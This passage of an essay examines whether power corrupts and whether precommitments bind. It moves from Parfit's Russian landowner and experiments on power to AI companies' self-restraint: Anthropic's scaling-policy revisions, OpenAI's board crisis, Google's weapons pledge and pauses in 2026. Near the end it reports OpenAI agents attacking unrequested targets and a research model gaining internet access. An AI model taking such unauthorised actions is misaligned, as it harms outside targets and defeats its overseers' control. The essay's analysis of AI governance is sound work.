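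Penalties can also support inner motives. Many people cooperate as long as others do, and stop when they see others cheating. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi (2007) isolated this motive from fear of punishment by exempting some participants from it. The exempt participants still contributed more to a common fund when they knew that the other members could be punished, since this made them less likely to be exploited. Ireland's charge on plastic shopping bags, introduced in 2002 at 15 cents a bag, cut their use by about 90%, and carrying one became faintly embarrassing. The charge was as small as the fine in Haifa, but it followed a publicity campaign that explained its purpose, and shoppers seem to have taken it as a sign of how decent people behave.

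Enforcement may even help form the values that later replace it. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) had one group play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that usually lasted long enough for the threat of retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. Another group played games that usually ended too soon for that. Both groups then played one-shot games with strangers who couldn't retaliate, and the people from the long games were more generous and more trustworthy.

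## When power changes the values of the person who holds it

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only if his wife agrees, and he asks her to promise to refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as dead and of the man who asks for her consent as someone else.

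Parfit (1973) invented this case in *Later selves and moral principles* to ask whether a person can bind someone he will become. There, the young man calls the older one "his later self". When Parfit retold the story in *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote "his corrupted later self", and much depends on whether "corrupted" is fair.

### A plan that the later self rejects

Suppose the young Russian values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and that he will reverse these values at forty-five. A naive chooser would expect his present feelings to last, sign nothing, and end up keeping the land. The Russian is a sophisticated chooser because he predicts the change and signs a document to guard against it. The document is a precommitment, but it holds only because his wife can refuse to revoke it.

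Resolve is of little use to the Russian. McClennen's argument persuades a later self mainly when the alternative was to pay for a binding commitment. If no unbreakable document is available, resolve requires the older man to give up an estate and gets him nothing he wants. He also fails Bratman's no-regret condition, since he would be glad to have kept the land. Gauthier's argument doesn't apply, because the peasants gave him nothing in return for the plan. During a dinner, a pianist might manage to follow Holton's advice not to reopen the question, but the Russian would have to avoid thinking about his own estates for decades.

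All of these accounts work better for a temptation like Mara's, which passes by breakfast. The Russian may never return to his earlier view, so nobody can tell him at forty-five that he will later be glad he kept his commitment.

Parfit separates the two cases by asking what the wife should do. Someone who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the request by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgment. The same goes for Ulysses at the mast. But when nothing clouds a person's judgment, most people think he can always release others from their promises to him. Parfit's example is a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

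If the Russian's judgment is clear, then, his wife should apparently give way. That is uncomfortable if he has merely grown greedy, but the opposite rule would be worse, because it would protect bad values from change as well as good ones. A young landowner with harsh views might sign a document forbidding him ever to forgive a tenant's debt, and then become kinder with age. Few people would want his wife to hold him to the document.

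It may help to ask why the change happened. If the Russian would have given up socialism even without an inheritance, his reasons for changing his mind probably deserve consideration. If his doubts began when he started receiving rent, he has reason to distrust them. This test is hard to apply to oneself, and it isn't decisive, since owning land might also teach him something true about farming.

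### Whether the old promise still binds

Parfit's view of personal identity gives the wife a way to refuse. He holds that a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, it can make sense to speak of a new self. The wife made her promise to the young man she married, and if he no longer exists in the sense that matters to her, nobody can release her from it.

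Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this follows one of Parfit's rules about promises but breaks another. Only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, which is why the older man can't release his wife. But nobody can bind someone else by promising, and the young man has signed away land that a different self will inherit. He doesn't own the land yet, unlike parents who give away their own estate, who may disappoint their heirs without wronging them.

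Beck adds that the wife is also twenty years older and may be a new self, whom the old promise doesn't bind. If her husband's change of heart counts as a death, she is his widow and can no longer give or refuse consent as his wife. But he has lost only his socialism. He still has many of his memories and much of his character, and perhaps some of his right to release her from the promise.

She could avoid all this by refusing simply because she thinks the peasants should have the land. His plan would then depend on her values lasting longer than his.

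Suppose the young man had promised the land to the peasants themselves, and they had built houses and planted orchards on it. They hold the claim, so only they can give it up. The older man still owes them the land after he stops being a socialist, just as a borrower still owes money after he stops liking the lender. He might say that another self made the promise. Parfit considers a man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, and thinks others could more plausibly answer, "It was you". But twenty years is a harder case than one morning, and Parfit finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as the psychological connections between the earlier and later selves weaken.

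The promise may also help in practice, even if the peasants could never enforce it. It gives him a reason to carry out the plan that comes from his honesty rather than his socialism, and a man who no longer cares about peasants may still hate to break his word. But the promise won't help if power weakens both values, which it might.

### Experiments on power

David Kipnis tested this in an early experiment, published in 1972 as "Does Power Corrupt?". He had 28 students supervise workers they couldn't see. Half could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, while the others could only use persuasion. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), the students with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated their workers lower and were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to outside causes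 such as pay. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the other students.

Offering a raise isn't corrupt if raises are part of the job. The low opinion of the workers is more worrying, because it suggests how power could weaken a value. If Irene believes that Paul works hard only because she pays him, she may respect him less and then feel less guilty about taking his field. But Kipnis had only 14 students in each group, so the difference over coffee is about six people.

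MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's study and asked a group of specialists, but found none. In his own pilot study, students with the extra powers used them in only one of 16 attempts, and their ratings of the workers didn't clearly differ from other students' ratings. The pilot was far too small to overturn Kipnis's result, which itself came from a study too small to establish much.

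Many later experiments had people imagine or remember having power. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, criticized the rigor of this research. Remembering power is different from having it, and participants may guess how the experimenters expect a powerful person to behave. Some of the results have also failed to replicate. In one well-known set of experiments, people who recalled having power became worse at taking another person's point of view, but Many Labs 3 (2016), which repeated ten psychology experiments at about twenty universities, found no such effect.

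In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues picked 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland at random to be leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide real money with anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. A leader could keep the standard division, give up a little so that the followers gained more, or take an extra 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points while the followers lost 180 in total. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money.

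| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 such decisions each. Beforehand, the students said what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% approved of taking the extra money. Bendahan and colleagues then gave some leaders more followers after five rounds and the fourth option after ten. Among leaders who hadn't approved of taking the money, 81% of those who gained power took it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of the others. Leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality test took less at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of added power. That effect was largest among leaders with high testosterone.

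The leaders' behavior clearly changed in these experiments, but their values may not have. Like Irene's guilt, a leader's reluctance may outweigh a gain of 50 points but not one of 150, so the fourth option could change her behavior without changing her values. Extra followers also spread the loss from 60 points for a single follower to 20 each for three, which may have seemed less cruel. Leaders whose power stayed the same took money about as often at the end as at the beginning, so merely holding a little power for 15 rounds didn't make them worse.

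Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied the same two things, how many followers and how many options leaders had, and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral questions. Having more options made leaders act more selfishly. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles. This change in reasoning is better evidence that the person changed, though it may not last beyond the experiment.

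Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they measured moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. The effect seemed to come from attention to moral issues, which power increased in people with a strong moral identity and reduced in those with a weak one.

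This result conflicts with the finding of Bendahan and colleagues that honesty gave no protection. The studies used different measures, and a person can score high on honesty without thinking of morality as central to who she is. The kind of power also differed, since DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, while the Swiss leaders had a new way to make money. If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power mostly brings out the values a person already has, and the young Russian's ideals might become stronger when he inherits. But their result concerns people whose moral identity is strong at the time, and he expects his to weaken.

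### Who ends up with power

Outside the laboratory, a cruel ruler may have been cruel long before he ruled. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes this as the alternative to Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. Ruthless people may rise to power more easily, in which case the powerful would be worse than average even if power changed nobody.

In "Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors" (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann call people malevolent if they have high levels of traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism, and cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples. Such people often want power badly, and some are charming, patient and willing to use violence to get it. Althaus and Baumann recommend research into tests for malevolence that people can't easily cheat.

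According to Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), the psychologist Dacher Keltner finds that considerate people are more likely to gain power in many settings, because others give it to those they expect to use it well. Once considerate people have power, they tend to think and act more selfishly.

Differences in selection compound over a career. Suppose one person in a hundred is malevolent, and that such a person is three times as likely as anyone else to win each of three promotions. Malevolent people will then hold 21% of the top posts. If colleagues recognize their malevolence and they are half as likely as anyone else to win each promotion, they will hold about one top post in 800. A violent struggle for a throne is probably closer to the first case, and a well-run hospital to the second.

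The two explanations call for different precautions. A good test for malevolence would help with selection, but the young Russian would pass it because he is sincere when he takes it. Choosing rulers by lottery would remove selection but leave any corrupting effect of power in place. Experiments like the Swiss one, which assign power at random, show that selection can't be the whole explanation. Foulk's *Being the boss* rules out selection in another way, by comparing the same employees on ordinary days and on days when the experiment made them feel powerful. They reported more abusive behavior toward co-workers on the powerful days, though feeling powerful for a day is only a small exposure to power.

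### Secure power with an AI adviser

In 2026, Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, debated a writer known as cousin_it about what people would do with far more power than any past ruler had. They imagined an AI that was much more capable than any human and obeyed one person or a small group. For about a month they exchanged drafts and revised them in response to each other. Both would prefer that nobody built such an AI, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagreed about how bad it would be if a few people controlled one anyway.

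Herd thinks the struggle for power corrupts people, while secure power would improve most of them. Past rulers were never secure. Many of them and their families faced torture or death if they lost power, and they needed other people's land and labor. They were also badly informed, because their subordinates had reasons to lie. Herd's example is a Soviet regional party chief who assured Khrushchev he could triple meat production. His mass slaughter of livestock crippled production for years.

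On Herd's account, a ruler with an obedient, honest and highly capable AI would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, he could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and he could find out the truth by asking the AI. Herd believes most people feel more goodwill than ill will toward others, and that they grow when they can listen to criticism without fear. Herd expects the ruler to become a better person over decades or centuries. He puts the risk of a horrible outcome at 1 to 10% for the people most likely to gain control, mainly because one of them might be a sadist or a psychopath. He says he is very uncertain and that the psychological evidence is indirect.

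But cousin_it draws the opposite conclusion from history, because subjects usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need to exploit anyone. In reply, cousin_it says that the early United States had little use for Native Americans' labor, and that this didn't protect them. Even a ruler with land and wealth to spare might prefer to share them with creatures he had made, or with a few favorites. A well-meaning one might force his religion or ideology on everybody.

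cousin_it also doesn't expect the AI to restrain the ruler. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, so they would choose an AI that agreed with them, and its flattery would slowly convince them that other people mattered less. If several rulers competed, the winners would probably be those who spent the least on ordinary people.

One reader objected that Herd had set the standard for goodness too low. Most people who harm others do it for profit or pleasure, and a good person won't do it even when there is something to gain. In the terms used for Irene, Herd's ruler might give other people's welfare only a very small weight, which is enough while kindness requires no sacrifice. If he wanted something that only other people could give up, such as their freedom to mock him, that small weight might not stop him from taking it. Herd grants that a ruler would still care about status, but thinks the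 easiest way to be admired would be to give people good lives.

In the Swiss experiments, the leaders were completely secure because their followers were passive and didn't know who the leaders were. Many took the money anyway, so security alone didn't make them generous. But they gained by taking the money, and Herd's argument is about a ruler who has almost nothing to gain by taking more. No experiment has tested that condition for long enough to see whether anyone improves.

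Commenters raised two objections to the idea that such a ruler would grow wiser. The first was that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment might never feel the need. The commenter who raised this objection imagined giving a three-year-old an AI that grants every request. The child would face only the difficulties it asked for, and there is little reason to expect it to grow into a wise adult.

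The other objection was that the AI would steer the ruler by how it framed questions. One AI might point out that he had contradicted what he said the day before, and offer to help him sort it out. Another might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, Christianity, or Scientology. Both would be honest, but an adviser has to choose which truths to mention, so whoever designs the AI would influence what sort of person the ruler becomes.

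Herd replied that the ruler needn't change. If he cares about other people even slightly more than he wishes them harm, he can tell the AI to make their lives better. Herd also thinks an AI this capable would flatter the ruler only if asked, and that the ruler would remember asking. That makes self-deception harder, but still not very hard, since Herd himself notes that people tend to double down on bad decisions and avoid those who ask painful questions, which could lead a ruler to order the flattery.

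Herd worries more about the alternative, in which many people have AI that could invent weapons. He expects that sooner or later somebody would build a weapon that nobody could defend against, so he thinks concentrated power may be the less dangerous of two bad options. cousin_it thinks that defenses would improve along with the weapons, and that ordinary people would need their own AI to resist the powerful.

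### Lapses that nobody can reverse

Much of the disagreement is about how the risk changes over time. Suppose a ruler starts out well but has a 1% chance each year of a lapse that nobody can undo, such as ordering the AI to silence all criticism forever. The chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of never having one levels off near 82%.

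| Years in power | No lapse, if the risk stays at 1% | No lapse, if the risk halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 82% |

The falling risk represents Herd's side, where security and honest advice steadily improve the ruler. The constant risk represents a ruler who never improves. That is closer to cousin_it's side but probably too optimistic for it, because the risk should rise if flattery makes the ruler worse. If the risk doubled every decade, he would have a 4% chance of lasting 50 years.

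Even on Herd's view, more than half of the total risk falls in the first ten years, before the ruler has had much time to improve. Assuming the ruler wasn't a sadist to begin with, the yearly risk would have to start at about 0.5% instead of 1% for the long-run chance of a good outcome to reach 90%, the bottom of Herd's 90 to 99% range.

The risk can also appear to fall when no ruler is improving. Suppose half of all possible rulers would never lapse and the other half have a 2% chance of lapsing each year. The average risk starts at 1%, then declines as the unreliable rulers drop out. About 57% would get through a century. A long record of good conduct is therefore as much evidence that a ruler was steady from the start as that power has improved him.

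Herd's figures also depend on one person staying in power. If a new ruler takes over every 20 years and the risk goes back to 1% each time, each ruler has an 86% chance of finishing without a lapse, but the chance that all five rulers in a century do so is only 47%. Replacing a ruler helps only when the successor can repair the damage from a lapse.

One commenter read Herd as assuming a small chance each day that the ruler asks the AI to help him become wiser, and pointed out that he might first ask for a change that ended his wish to improve. If the chance each year is 4% for the request for wisdom and 1% for the harmful request, the request for wisdom comes first 80% of the time. If comfort lowers its chance to 1% as well, the two requests are equally likely to come first.

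If someone like the Russian's wife could block nine lapses out of ten, a constant risk of 1% a year would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through a century would rise from 37% to 90%, even if her husband did not improve at all. But he has to give her that power before he inherits. Herd doubts that a ruler who already held secure power would bind himself to any future course, because he would be giving up his freedom.

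## Voluntary restraint by companies that build advanced AI

The Russian's document could constrain him because his wife could refuse to revoke it. Several companies that build advanced AI have also promised to restrain themselves in future, mostly without giving anyone outside the company the power to enforce the promise. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has made the most detailed of these promises.

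### What Anthropic said about pausing

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, much as biologists sort laboratories by the germs they can safely handle. Level 3 included models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, perhaps by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each level required certain security and safety measures. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

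Anthropic could get out of its commitment in two ways. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. And in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition didn't count. In a footnote, Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

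Anthropic presented the pause as central. It wrote in its announcement that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic later broadened the exception to its commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI trace this change to the second version of the policy, in which Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate. The main promise remained, however, and in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still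 opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

| Version | Date | When Anthropic would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The same, unless a rival is about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
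| 3.0 | February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, and it may consider pausing in other cases |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it granted that this had not happened yet. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it turned measures such as security strong enough to stop theft by most governments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would follow only under certain conditions.

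In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review a report if it covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

By July, four smaller revisions had followed. One strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another cut the required audience for the full risk reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. In April, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company also clarified that it might pause even when no rule required it. It was always free to do that, so outsiders can learn something about its intentions from the addition, but the company made no new commitment.

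### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the rewriting at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long defense of the new version, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it foresees the future well enough, but harder to do the right thing if it doesn't.

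Karnofsky's main example is what he calls a gray zone, where a company cannot show whether a risk is low or high. The original plan assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous, so that a company could pause and point to the evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic put its level-3 protections in place because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping someone make a weapon was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this situation would persuade nobody and look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

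The next levels were harder still, since people generally understood them to require protection against government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without stopping for what could be years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that each new model fell short of the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He compares the new roadmap to aiming for a personal record in a race, which makes a person run faster than aiming for a world record does.

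The argument depends on two probabilities. Let *f* be the chance that a rule written today will fit the circumstances in which it applies. Let *w* be the chance that the company, left to its own judgment, would wrongly go ahead when it should pause. Suppose wrongly going ahead does 10 units of harm and a pointless pause does 5. The rule is then better than discretion if 10*fw* is greater than 5(1 − *f*).

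| Chance that the rule fits | The rule is better if the company would otherwise go wrong more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% of the time |
| 50% | 50% of the time |
| 30% | never |

Karnofsky argues mainly that *f* is low, and his critics argue mainly that *w* is high. If both are right, whether the rule is better depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is 100 instead of 10, a rule with only a 30% chance of fitting is better as long as the company would go wrong more than about 12% of the time. The policy was meant to prevent catastrophes, where the harm is large, so the low odds of writing a good rule are not enough reason to reject one.

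The company itself estimates *f* when it decides whether its rule still fits, and its motive to decide that the rule no longer fits is strongest just before the rule begins to hurt the company. Holton's advice not to reopen a resolution addresses this problem, but a company whose job includes updating its policy will find that advice hard to follow. Karnofsky answers that revising this policy was not easy and took a year of effort. He also thinks that waiting until the last moment to revise it would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

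His own account includes evidence that public goals work. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons without the policy. The work required help from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks they gave it because everyone knew the company had publicly set the goal. That is a reason to keep public goals, though it doesn't show that they will still work when missing one no longer halts any work.

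### What people thought the policy meant

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast, and he holds the company responsible for that. One commenter on his post replied that Anthropic's employees had told people this, including the commenter on more than a dozen occasions. The employees were often answering the complaint that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push forward the state of AI. They said the policy was different because it was explicit, and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

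The same commenter had repeatedly told staff that no company could meet the security standard the policy implied, and that Anthropic would end up changing it. Employees answered that the company was on track. If this account is right, at least one outsider foresaw the difficulty that Karnofsky describes.

Karnofsky has said that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. One of the people critics quote, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, says they have mischaracterized his remark. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Williams and Freund, who on balance support the new version, agree that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and failed to correct them.

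### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

The board could change Anthropic's policy whenever it liked, but what the company told the public and the British government makes it hard to accept that there was no commitment to break. A marriage vow is also a commitment, even though the couple can divorce.

Anthropic's directors could always release the company from the policy after merely consulting the trust, whereas Ulysses's crew would refuse to untie him. The policy was a resolution, and the company would suffer some embarrassment for dropping it.

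Version 3.0 is what a sophisticated chooser would write. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company will pause for long on its own because of such a policy, so he rules out plans that depend on such a pause and picks the best of the rest, as Mara does when she assumes she will play. Williams and Freund reason the same way when they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that companies won't follow.

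McClennen would ask why the branch was unavailable, since nobody was stopping Anthropic from pausing, and what the company had learned that it had not foreseen. Competition was foreseen, because the 2023 article that introduced such policies already discussed what would happen if careful companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. The gray zone is a better candidate. However, a resolute agent carries out a plan only if it was worth adopting, and Karnofsky now thinks that a promise to pause unilaterally never was. McClennen's theory can fault Anthropic for irresolution only if Karnofsky is wrong about that.

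On Bratman's view, the company should ask whether it would later be glad to have paused and would regret having gone ahead. Karnofsky expects it would regret the pause, while his critics expect it would regret going ahead, possibly when it is too late to matter. The no-regret condition doesn't settle which forecast is right, but Bratman's theory does bear on when the company reconsiders. Anthropic reconsidered before any model had triggered a pause, so it was in a better position to judge than the pianist with the wine in front of him, although the temptation was already in view.

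On Gauthier's theory, the answer depends on whom the company owed restraint to. A constrained maximizer cooperates only with others it expects to cooperate, so it owes no restraint to rivals who would race ahead. Anthropic adopts nearly this rule in Version 3.0, promising to match its rivals' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all its close rivals are being careful. But the rule depends on translucency, or being able to tell, at least partly, whether others will cooperate. Karnofsky admits that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good its rivals' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are, so this promise may seldom apply.

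Karnofsky also denies that the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because some of them would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would see it that way too. His point holds only if those companies prefer racing even to a slowdown that everyone joins. In that case, Gauthier's argument gives them no reason to agree to mutual restraint.

Anthropic's position is different toward people who took jobs there because of the policy or defended it in public, because they have already done their part, like the neighbor who has already helped with the harvest. On Gauthier's 1994 test, the company should keep its promise to them as long as it ends up no worse off than if it had never made one. If the policy had brought it recruits and goodwill worth 5, it should accept a pause of a few months that loses it 3, but not a pause of several years that loses it 50.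 The test would therefore have supported a more limited promise than Anthropic made, though Anthropic kept to even less than that.

The old policy was a plan that Anthropic could revise, and Karnofsky gives serious reasons for revising it. Good reasons for the revision don't change the fact that Anthropic broke a promise to people who had already acted on it. Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy, because no model triggered the pause commitment before the company removed it.

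### OpenAI's founders and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2017 its founders discussed setting up a company to raise money, and Elon Musk wanted to control it. In emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever wrote for himself and Greg Brockman that this would give Musk a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can). Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but Sutskever answered that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". He also asked Sam Altman, another founder, why he wanted so much to be chief executive.

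Brockman and Sutskever were arguing for relying on structure instead of character, which doesn't require thinking badly of Musk. Making this argument also had a downside for them, because Musk stopped funding OpenAI and left its board early in 2018. But values aren't the only explanation for why they made it. People often notice the danger of absolute power sooner when somebody else is about to hold it, and Brockman and Sutskever would have lost their own influence if Musk had won.

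In a Bloomberg interview in June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, said that nobody should trust one person with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him. Accepting this restraint required no sacrifice from him as long as the board didn't try to fire him.

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

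The board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it, but it had no way to keep the staff, and without them there would be little left to govern. Many employees trusted Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly. They also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Employees had both reasons to sign the letter, so it is hard to tell from the letter which mattered more. An outside law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

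### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew it. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed things the company would not build, including weapons and any surveillance technology that violated international norms.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have, so keeping to its principles may have cost it less than the contract's full value.

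In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Someone could hold that view sincerely, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the pressures on Google had also changed. Rivals had begun to work with the military, and in 2024 Google had fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

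Staff pressure explains the pledge at least as well as the company's values do, and the weakening of that pressure helps explain why the company later dropped the pledge. A change of leadership doesn't explain the reversal, because Pichai was in charge both times.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on August 18 the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

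Both pauses were real restraint, but together they lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A company that loses control of its systems risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of its customers, so it has reason to stop whether or not it cares about the people its systems could harm.

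Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

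Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the delay's length, because other companies would keep working and Anthropic's smaller experiments would continue. Both assessments can be right, since the first concerns Anthropic's lead and the second concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive. Together they support Karnofsky's point that restraint by one company can set it back a great deal while gaining the world little time.

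Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether the pause would really delay Anthropic's work. One suggested that the company might have just finished training a model and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another answered that faking such a public pause would invite an employee to expose it. A third thought that Amodei would not sacrifice the company's reputation for so small a gain unless superintelligence were only months away. On that view, reputation is weakest as a motive for restraint when restraint matters most, as in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

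Anthropic had reason to repair its reputation that month. On November 18, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also pointed to the pause commitment that Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Amodei announced the delay twelve days after the statement, but the company must have decided on it earlier, since the training had been due to start in November.

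Other pressures may have contributed. Amodei presents the delay as a demonstration of principles that he wants Congress to turn into law, and a company that already follows a rule can argue for it more convincingly. Safety also helps Anthropic recruit. To spread good practices, Amodei asks people who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Because Anthropic often benefits in such ways from behaving well, its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if behaving well hurt it. Pressure from investors is the least likely explanation, because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19 and its new shareholders had little to gain from a later model.

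A comment on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If the chance of a good outcome were 80% with Anthropic building superintelligence quickly and 60% with anyone else building it, stopping alone would make things worse. The arithmetic is correct, but any company can use it. If three companies each believe that they are the careful one, each will keep going, and at least two of them will be mistaken. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for deciding this, so the promise depends on his judgment and on his still being in charge.

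### Why a company's resolve can fade

A person who keeps a resolution remembers making it, but a company has to rely on its documents and its current staff, many of whom may have joined after it made a promise. Suppose a company with 100 employees makes a promise, then doubles in size every year while 15% of the remaining original staff leave each year. After three years, about 61 of its 800 employees, fewer than one in ten, were there when it made the promise.

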